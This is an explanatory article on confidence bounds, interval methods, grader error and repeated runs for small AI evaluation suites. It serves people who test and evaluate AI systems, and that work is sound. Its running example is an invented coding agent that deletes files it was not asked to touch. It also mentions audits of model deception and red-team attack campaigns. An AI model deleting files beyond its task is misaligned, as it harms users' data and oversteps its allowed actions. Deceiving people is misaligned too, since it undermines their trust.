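# Confidence bounds for pass rates from small, correlated evaluation suites, and what a few dozen cases can show

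## What a pass rate from a small suite estimates

Developers test an AI system by running it on prepared situations and grading what it does. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. Developers use it to compare versions of a system, catch old faults that return and decide whether to release. It often comes from a few dozen situations. The same system would score somewhat differently on another day or on other situations, so the pass rate is only an estimate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence bound, a limit on the true failure rate computed from the results by a rule that is right a known share of the time. The bound takes one line of code to compute, but it is harder to say which failure rate it applies to and how much independent evidence the runs contain.

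### Forty cases, three runs each

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that works on programming tasks by itself, running commands and editing files) sometimes deletes files it wasn't asked to touch. Users have reported eight such incidents. The developer writes five similar test cases for each incident, 40 in total, then changes the agent to remove the fault and runs the new version three times on each case. The agent doesn't wrongly delete a file in any of the 120 runs. The example is invented, but its proportions are typical.

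A *case* is a prompt or scripted task with a rule for grading the result. A *run* is one execution of a case with fresh randomness. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so two runs of one case can end differently. Engineers often call runs *seeds*, after the number that starts a random-number generator, so "three seeds" means three runs of each case. A *suite* is the set of cases that measures one behaviour, here all 40. Cases that share a template, a document or a code repository form a *family*, as do the five that grew out of one incident. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial", and statisticians call a family a "cluster".

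The *grader* is whatever applies the rule. For deleted files, it can be a short program that compares the disk before and after each run. Deception is harder to detect mechanically, so developers usually have a second language model judge the transcript. The choice of judge can matter more than anything else in the set-up. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft pipeline for such audits and tests it on 120 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 judged 80% of the conversations free of deception, while xAI's Grok 4.3 judged 95% of the same conversations free of it. GPT-5.5, judging its own conversations, gave a rate of 82%, close to Opus 4.7's, but the two judges disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. A failure rate therefore always depends on the grader, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the grader's errors.

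Suites of this size are common, mostly because good cases are scarce. A fault known from eight incidents gives only eight real cases to start from, and Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The need for expert labour also limits suite size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite CUAD, whose 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million in the time of law students and attorneys. They describe FrontierMath as the work of more than 60 mathematicians, with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems each. MLE Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions, and a serious attempt at one involves training a model, so each run also takes computing time. A language model can write more cases, but there may still be few of each kind. ASSERT's 120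 model-written cases covered six forbidden behaviours in four kinds of conversation, which left five cases for each combination.

Anthropic also defends small suites on the grounds that changes to an agent tend to have large effects early in development, and a small sample can detect a large effect. If the old agent deleted files in half of its runs and the new one in none, 40 cases are plenty to show that something changed. But they are much weaker evidence of how often the new agent still fails. An agent that failed once in a hundred runs would have about a 30% chance of completing 120 independent runs without a failure.

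### One clean result and three failure rates

The developer might use the 120 runs to judge whether the new version still deletes files in these 40 cases, whether it deletes files in other cases of the same kind, or whether it deletes users' files. These questions differ in their *target population*, the situations that a claim about the failure rate covers. The *failure rate* is the probability that a run fails, averaged over the target population, so it is undefined until someone names that population. The true pass rate is one minus the failure rate.

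Take the 40 cases alone. Write p₁ for the probability that a run of case 1 fails, p₂ for case 2, and so on. The failure rate is then

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀) / 40.

The only uncertainty here comes from the randomness of the runs. A case that fails one time in five will pass three runs in a row 51% of the time, so a few of the 40 may sometimes fail even though they passed all three runs. More runs of the same cases would eventually reveal these failures.

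For other cases of the same kind, the failure rate is the average of p over every case that the developer might have written for this fault by the same method. More runs of the suite cannot determine this average. If 5% of such cases make the agent delete files every time and the other 95% never do, forty cases drawn independently from this population have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of the bad ones. The failure rate would then be exactly zero on the suite but 5% in the population, and the developer could run the suite a thousand more times without seeing a failure.

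The rate for users is also an average of p, but over the situations that arise in real work, each weighted by how often it arises. The suite supplies neither the situations nor the weights, so it could overstate or understate the risk to users. The developer wrote the cases to provoke the fault, so an ordinary session may well carry less risk than a case does. But a real session may last for hours in a repository that resembles none of the eight incidents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and passing must reflect a general property of the system rather than a learned ability to pass that test. A larger sample helps with only the first. Fogliato and colleagues write that extra transcripts in their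 own audit only tighten the estimate for the population that the audit's design created, and that a claim about deployment traffic also needs "a sampling or bridging argument".

### What the 95% refers to

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the results by a fixed rule. Over many repetitions, a stated share of these ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Somebody worried about failures mostly needs the upper end. A one-sided 95% *upper bound* is a limit that lies at or above the true failure rate in 95% of repetitions. For 120 runs without a failure, the bound would be about 2.5% if all the runs were independent, but three runs of the same case generally are not independent.

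*Coverage* is how often a method's interval contains the true value when the sampling is repeated. It can be measured by simulation, where the true value is known. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy and generated 200 artificial sets of results from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the standard textbook interval, which relies on the bell curve, contained it 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, even though the assumptions about independence held.

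The probability that a failure rate is below its 95% upper bound can differ greatly from 95%, though people commonly assume the two are equal. Suppose a developer tries 100 fixes and tests each with 120 independent runs. If all 120 runs pass, the upper bound is 2.5%. Ten of the fixes work completely, and 90 leave a failure rate of 3%. All ten good fixes pass every run. Each bad fix passes every run with probability 0.97¹²⁰, or 2.6%, so about 2.3 of the 90 do. About 12.3 fixes therefore pass every run, and 2.3 of those have a failure rate above the bound. Given a clean result, the bound is correct about 81% of the time.

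The method still achieves its stated 95% coverage. A bad fix produces at least one failure 97% of the time, and the computed bound then rises above 3% and is correct. The 95% applies to the procedure over all possible results, clean or not. It can't alone tell us what share of clean results to believe, because that share also depends on how many of the fixes were good to begin with.

A Bayesian *credible interval* adds the missing information by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. A 95% credible interval does contain the failure rate with 95% probability, given the prior. The 81% figure above comes from the same kind of calculation, with the record of 10 good fixes in 100 as the prior. Few developers have such a record, so most have to choose a prior. With a few dozen cases and no failures, that choice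 can strongly affect the answer.

Both the bound and its coverage depend on what counts as a repetition. The developer could repeat the test on the same 40 cases with fresh randomness or write 40 new cases each time, and the results would scatter by different amounts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. The model scores 50% every time on those problems, but its score on freshly drawn problems would vary about as much as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses.

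Real benchmarks can come fairly close to that extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Pooling a model's 495 runs under one prompt as if they were independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems themselves.

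The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two targets in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of a guide to evaluation statistics. Performance on the fixed questions is "benchmark accuracy", and performance on the wider universe of similar questions is "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to allow for the selection of questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Ye recommends the fixed set for reporting on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population when the problems stand in for a range of tasks. By that rule, "the agent no longer fails on our 40 cases" is a claim about a fixed set, while "the agent no longer deletes files" is a claim about a wider population.

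### Cases as a sample from a larger population

The usual way to justify the wider claim comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic that much later work takes as its starting point. Miller proposes to treat the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". The score on question i then has two parts,

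sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over endless runs, and εᵢ is the luck of the particular run. For n independently drawn questions with one run each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ from one another and E[σ²] is the average variance due to the luck of the run. If the questions at hand are the whole target, the first term drops out. If they stand for a larger population it stays, and only more questions reduce it.

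This view is attractive because it addresses what people want to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, points out that hardly anybody cares about the particular items in a benchmark, and that people report the score because they expect it to generalise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls the population a "question universe". If we assume one, conclusions should generally hold for a new set of questions with the same spread of difficulty. For the file-deleting agent, the universe would contain every case the developer could have written about unwanted deletions, and the 40 cases would be a sample from it.

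Miller's argument supposes that test cases are drawn at random, but developers choose theirs. An opinion pollster has a sampling frame, a list of the population from which to pick respondents at random. *Exchangeability*, a weaker substitute, is the assumption that the cases in the suite could have been swapped with those left out without making any difference. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), a study of agent comparisons on public benchmarks, concludes that without either a sampling frame or exchangeability, its results cannot support population claims about future submissions. The same reasoning applies to test cases. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and they call the idea that these are a sample from a larger population "an idealisation".

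Many benchmarks aren't random samples either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material because it is easy to get. Hand-written suites are even further from random samples. In the running example, the eight incidents are the ones that users noticed and reported, and the five cases in each family are the variations the developer thought of.

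## Bounds when every case is independent

Suppose the developer runs each of the 40 cases once, and the cases are an independent random sample from the target population. Each case then fails with probability p, the failure rate, and the number of failures follows the *binomial distribution*. The methods below all use that number to calculate a range for p, and they all rely on independence. The developer can't enter the 120 runs as n = 120, because three runs of one case tend to agree. Cases from one family may also fail together, so even n = 40 is optimistic for this suite.

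### The textbook interval

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results scatters around the true value in roughly a bell curve. With k failures in n cases, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical gap between the observed rate and the true one. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Bowyer and colleagues point out that several recent papers on model evaluation, including Miller's, recommend or use this formula.

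Ten failures in 40 cases give a sensible range, from 11.6% to 38.4%. Two failures give −1.8% to 11.8%, but a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the estimated failure rate p̂ is zero, so its standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That would mean the agent never deletes a file it shouldn't, which 40 cases can't establish.

The same problems occur with real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for 15 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and for a 20-question benchmark from LangChain, a maker of software for building agents. In the LangChain benchmark, a model spells out strings of letters using 26 tools, one per letter. Some of the textbook intervals had no width, and others extended outside the possible range of 0% to 100%.

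The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate varies, so when every case passes, the interval shrinks to zero width. An agent that fails 1% of the time passes all 40 independent cases 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and each time the interval misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 33% of the time. The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, has the same defect. It draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary, but samples drawn from 40 passes contain only passes, so their averages don't vary at all.

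### Three better intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a repair in 1927. It keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from the true rate instead of the observed one. Since nobody knows the true rate, take each possible value of p in turn and keep it if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that this p would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

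Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the *Wilson interval*:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With no failures, the condition reduces to p ≤ z²/(n + z²). For 40 cases, the upper bound is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%. The centre of the interval is the failure rate the developer would get after adding about 1.9 imaginary failures and 1.9 imaginary passes to the results, which is why the interval always has some width and stays between 0% and 100%.

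The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, drops the bell curve and works with binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k.

The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the failure rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of producing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing that many or more. For two failures in 40 cases, the upper end is 16.9%. Statisticians call the method exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. But failures come in whole numbers, so the coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is wider than necessary.

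The third method is Bayesian and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The probability of k failures in n cases is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling gives a distribution for p known as Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. This interval is closely related to the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(1 + k, n − k), so the uniform prior has the same effect on the upper end as adding one passing case.

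Here are all four 95% intervals for the failure rate, for 40 cases:

| Failures in 40 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 2 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| 10 | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% | 12.7% to 41.2% | 14.2% to 40.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters with ten failures, but with two, the textbook interval's upper limit is about five percentage points lower than the others, and the upper limit is the one that matters for safety. For the agent that fails 1% of the time, the textbook interval contains the true failure rate in 33% of tests, compared with 94% for the Wilson and Beta intervals and 99% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

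After a clean result, the Beta interval starts at 0.06%, so if the fix is complete and the true rate is exactly zero, the interval always excludes it. A developer who only wants an upper bound can avoid this problem by ignoring the lower end.

### How the methods did in simulation

Bowyer and colleagues compared the four methods and the bootstrap in the simulation described earlier, with test sizes from 3 to 100 questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations in all, drawing the true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100% and making every question an independent pass or fail. They computed each interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers. Based on the repeats, the standard error of the measured coverage was about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

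The textbook and bootstrap intervals both fell well short of their stated coverage. All the methods improved as the number of questions grew, but only the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the intended coverage at the small sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage was above its stated level. For any coverage the textbook and bootstrap intervals achieved, another method could have achieved it with a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval, either of which takes a line or two of code with the Python library SciPy.

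The good result for the Beta interval is less impressive than it looks, because a 95% credible interval must contain the truth 95% of the time on average when the true accuracies come from the same distribution as the prior. Critics often object that Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, so a test with a wrong prior is more informative.

Bowyer and colleagues reply that they chose a uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone would determine the error bars. They say a more informative prior could give tighter intervals, but the information needed to choose one is usually missing or unreliable. They also tested cases where the uniform prior was wrong, by drawing the true accuracies from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and by fixing the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. The mismatch mostly made the Beta intervals too wide, and this effect shrank fairly quickly as the number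 of questions grew. Across their experiments, the Beta intervals' coverage was generally at least as high as the textbook interval's.

That answers the objection for ordinary benchmarks, where models get a fair share of the questions wrong. It is a weaker answer for a safety suite, where the failure rates of interest may be 1% or less and often no case fails. After 40 passes and no failures, the uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 7.0% on the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives 4.7%, which is a third lower.

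Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated pass rates somewhat closer to 0% and 100%, from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from real benchmark results. For pass/fail data, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals scored best on a measure that combines width with coverage. Arawjo recommends Wilson for 10 to 100 cases, mainly to keep to non-Bayesian methods throughout, and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases.

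### The bound after no failures

A developer with a clean result mostly needs one number, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 40 cases, the bound is 7.2%. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 40. The bound is lower than the 8.8% in the table because the two-sided interval puts only half of its 5% error at the upper end.

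A simple approximation gives the bound without a calculator. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996, so p is about 3/n. Kaur traces this approximation, called the *rule of three*, to a 1983 article on clinical data by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is conservative because it slightly overstates the bound.

| Independent cases, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
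|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Halving the bound takes twice as many cases. A single failure in 40 cases raises the exact bound from 7.2% to 11.3%, and a suite with one failure would need 64 cases to bring it back to 7.2%.

The choice of method matters a little. After 40 cases with no failures, the one-sided Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 6.3%, which is too low. An agent with a true failure rate of 6.5% passes all 40 cases 6.8% of the time, so the Wilson bound falls below the true rate more often than the permitted 5%. The uniform-prior bound is 7.0%, which is the exact bound for 41 cases rather than 40. The exact formula is the best of the three for a clean result because it is just as easy to compute and its coverage never falls below 95%.

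### What a clean result can rule out

The same formula gives the probability that an agent with a known failure rate passes every case. As above, the agent that fails 1% of the time passes all 40 independent cases in two tests out of three. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time does so in 96% of tests. Kaur calls this probability *false certification* and computes it for public safety suites. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520. Reducing it below 5% at that failure rate takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites in the analysis has 2,100. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

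These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, so they don't show that any particular model failed or that one suite is better designed than another. The suites also measure different things. Kaur notes that the 250 prompts counted for XSTest are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The term "false certification" may also mislead, because it means the chance that a bad system gets a clean result, not the share of systems with clean results that are bad.

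Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The company may have a commercial interest in the paper's argument for skilled attack campaigns over larger sets of fixed prompts, which is a reason to read that argument with some care. The affiliation doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A bound treats every failure rate below it alike, but a clean result also bears on which of those rates is more likely. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a change has halved the failure rate from p to p/2. Kaur measures the evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a clean result on n independent cases, the ratio in favour of the lower rate is

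[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Forty clean cases favour a failure rate of 2.5% over one of 5% by about 2.8 to 1. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the lower one now has a probability of 74%. But the same result favours 0.5% over 1% by only about 1.2 to 1, which would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 55%. An agent with either of these rates would probably pass all 40 cases, so a pass is only weak evidence for the lower one.

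A clean result on a suite of 40 prompts can double the odds in favour of a halved rate only if the original rate is at least 3.4%, and can multiply them by ten only if it is at least 10.6%. Rarer failures need larger suites. Kaur calculates that at an original rate of 1%, a clean result doubles the odds with 138 prompts and multiplies them by ten with 458. At 0.1%, the suite needs 1,386 and 4,602 prompts respectively. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

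The size of the shift the developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and starts from even odds. The regulator should then require evidence of at least 100 to 1. Evidence that strong takes 915 clean prompts for a halving from 1%, and 9,204 for a halving from 0.1%.

Kaur shows that whether one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the failure rates being compared, and this is easy to reproduce for 40 cases. Between rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the higher rate by 1.6 to 1, while a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to 1. Between 5% and 2.5%, one failure favours the lower rate by about 1.4 to 1, because at 5% we would expect two failures. When a rate is compared with half that rate, the two results are equally informative if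 the higher rate is roughly 1.7%, and below that one failure is more informative.

The reasoning above applies to choosing between two failure rates. If the question is instead whether the system can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible failure is nearly enough to show that it can, while a run with no failures provides almost no evidence that it can't.

A small suite can also provide more evidence if it uses cases that a faulty system would usually fail. Kaur generalises the ratio to any test procedure, with q₁ as the chance that the procedure provokes a failure if the system is unsafe and q₀ as the chance if it is acceptable. Each independent trial with a clean result then favours the acceptable system by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). An attack campaign with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10% gives 9 to 1 from a single clean trial. With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 85% it gives only 1.5 to 1, because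 the campaign breaks acceptable systems almost as often as unsafe ones. These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate q₁, the developer must run the same procedure on a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last.

### When the grader misses failures

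In practice a pass means that the grader found nothing wrong, although so far it has meant that the agent behaved correctly. A program that compares the local disk before and after a run could miss a file deleted on a remote server, and a model judge can overlook a deception that a careful reader would catch.

Let m be the share of true failures that the grader passes. The rate of detected failures is then p(1 − m). A clean result bounds only the detected rate, so the bound on p is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If the grader passes a fifth of true failures, the bound for 40 clean cases rises from 7.2% to 9.0%. If it passes half of them, the bound is 14.4%.

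Graders can also raise false alarms. If f is the share of correct runs that the grader fails, the detected rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (detected rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

With m = 20% and f = 5%, ten detected failures in 40 runs give an estimated true failure rate of 26.7%, close to the raw 25%. Two detected failures give an estimate of zero, because a grader with that false-alarm rate would flag two of 40 correct runs on average.

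These corrections treat m and f as known. Usually the developer estimates them from a handful of examples, which can add more uncertainty than the suite does. Suppose the developer shows the grader ten transcripts of known failures and it catches eight. The best estimate of m is 20%, but the upper end of the exact 95% interval is 55.6%. To keep the overall error at 5%, we can allow 2.5% for the suite and 2.5% for the grader. The bound on the detected rate is then 8.8%, and the bound on the failure rate is 8.8/0.444, or 19.8%. This bound still assumes that the ten known failures are typical of the new agent's failures.

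Arawjo simulated a common practice in which researchers check a model judge against human ratings on a few items, report high agreement and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Tests that should find a false difference 5% of the time found one far more often. For pass/fail scores, a judge with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) still led to false findings about 37% of the time. Agreement measures don't show whether the judge's few errors are all in the same direction.

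Arawjo used real essays to show how this can happen. He had six models from different providers grade 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and averaged their scores. In a check on 30 essays per topic, the panel reached what is conventionally called "substantial agreement" with trained human raters. Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

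Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, implements a remedy called *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random subset of the items, and the method uses the average gap between their verdicts and the judge's on that subset to correct the judge's average on the full set. If a judge fails 4% of 1,000 transcripts, and the labeled subset shows that it misses failures in a further 4% of transcripts, the corrected failure rate is 8%. The interval also widens to allow for the small number of labels. In the essay example, the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction (p = 0.31).

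A suite of 40 cases gains little from this. The package requires at least 50 judged items for the correction and at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30. The benefit comes from having many more judged items than labelled ones. With N items in all, N_lab of them labelled, and a squared correlation of ρ² between judge and human, the labels are worth about

N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)).

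With ρ² = 0.4, the lowest value that Arawjo considers worthwhile, 30 labels among 1,000 items are worth about 49 labels without the judge. Thirty labels among 40 items would be worth about 33, so the judge would save the developer three readings.

The correction also fails in much the same way as the textbook interval. If the judge and the human agree on every labelled item, the estimated error is zero and the method treats the judge as perfect. This is likely when failures are rare, because a random sample of 30 transcripts may not contain one. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labels for each version under test, one in which the judge misses a failure and one in which it raises a false alarm. But if the full set is small enough for people to grade, as 40 transcripts usually are, the advice is to have them grade all of it.

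## Repeated runs of the same case

The bounds in the last section assume one run of each case, but the developer ran each of the 40 cases three times. The second and third runs add some information, but less than 80 new cases would, because a case that passed once is more likely than average to pass again. How much they add depends on whether failures come from a few cases that fail consistently or from chance within each case.

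### Two sources of variation

Miller's formula in the first section divides the variance of a score into differences between cases and the luck of each run. It extends easily to repeated runs. For n cases drawn independently from the target population, with T runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

Here σ_b² is the variance of the failure probabilities pᵢ between cases. The variance within a case, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when cases fail about half the time and zero when each case either always passes or always fails. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls σ_b² the "data variance" and σ_w² the "prediction variance".

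For pass/fail results, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one run of a randomly drawn case. Extra runs of the same cases shrink only the second term of the formula, while new cases shrink both terms.

### What three runs are worth

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same case. If ρ is 0, all cases have the same failure probability, and rerunning an old case gives as much information as running a new one. If ρ is 1, each case either always fails or never does, so a second run adds no information. Once a case has failed, its next run fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, that probability is 55%.

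Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

p(1 − p)/(nT) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that nT independent runs would have. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation between runs inflates that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate. Three runs of each case with ρ = 0.5 have a design effect of 2, so the developer's 120 runs have an effective sample size of 60. Adding more runs of the same cases can't raise the effective sample size above n/ρ, which is 80 here.

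For a failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, the standard errors are:

| Design | Runs | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 1 run each | 40 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 40 cases, 3 runs each | 120 | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 40 cases, 10 runs each | 400 | 73 | 3.5 points |
| 40 cases, unlimited runs | – | 80 | 3.4 points |
| 120 cases, 1 run each | 120 | 120 | 2.7 points |

Going from three runs per case to ten takes 280 more runs and reduces the standard error by less than half a point. Repeated runs help more when a developer compares two versions on the same cases, because much of the difference between cases then cancels out. The table also treats all 40 cases as independent, which is optimistic for cases written in families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found that variants of one template add little information.

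### The bound after 120 clean runs

It is tempting to enter n = 120 in the exact formula and report an upper bound of 2.5%. Using the effective sample size instead gives these bounds:

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

A result with no failures can't show which row applies, because the estimated variance is zero both between and within cases, which makes ρ zero divided by zero. The developer could use ρ from the old version of the agent, which did fail, but that value may no longer apply, because the fix may have removed the failures that happened every time and left the occasional ones, or the reverse.

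The developer can avoid this problem by counting a case as failed if any of its three runs fails. That gives 40 independent results with no failures, for which the exact bound is 7.2%. This bound applies to the probability that a new case fails at least once in three runs. A single run can't fail more often than that, so 7.2% is also a valid bound on the failure rate, whatever ρ is. The extra runs don't lower the bound, but they strengthen the claim, because one run per case would have supported 7.2% only for a single attempt.

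The bounds in the middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean result. If the pᵢ follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5, an exact calculation gives 4.0% instead of 4.9%. For three runs per case and small failure rates, the approximation is always conservative, and it is a smaller problem than not knowing ρ.

Some methods designed for repeated runs can mislead badly here. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method that gives every question its own uniform prior. Applied to the 120 clean runs, it would estimate a failure rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 25%. The estimate is this high because each of the 40 cases has only three results to outweigh a prior centred on 50%, so the prior raises the estimated failure rate for every case. This does little harm in ranking models, the method's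 main purpose, because the prior shifts all their scores by the same rule. Even with a better prior, the interval would cover only the average over the given questions, so it wouldn't answer the developer's question about new cases.

### Measured values of ρ

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ on two benchmarks for AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. GAIA's questions require reasoning and tool use, and have three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, and eight model set-ups 64 times on each of 50 FRAMES questions.

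On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. At ρ = 0.30, three runs of one case give about as much information as 1.9 separate cases, and at 0.77 about as much as 1.2. The value of 0.30 is the least certain, since the validation set has only 26 questions at that level and GPT-4o answered 6.6% of them correctly.

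A developer who used the paper's formula with three runs per case would overestimate ρ. The formula estimates σ_b² by the variance of the case averages, but chance variation between runs adds σ_w²/T to that variance. With a true ρ of 0.3 and three runs, the formula gives about 0.43. The paper's own results show this effect for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Subtracting σ_w²/T from the variance of the averages removes most of the error.

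The paper also gives two incompatible formulas for the standard error. The first divides by the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent, while the second splits the variance as above. For GPT-4o on the 53 validation questions at GAIA's easiest level, the first formula would give a margin of ±1.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report a margin of ±8.7 points, about six times as wide, which matches the second formula. Using the first formula for a suite with many repeats will badly overstate its precision.

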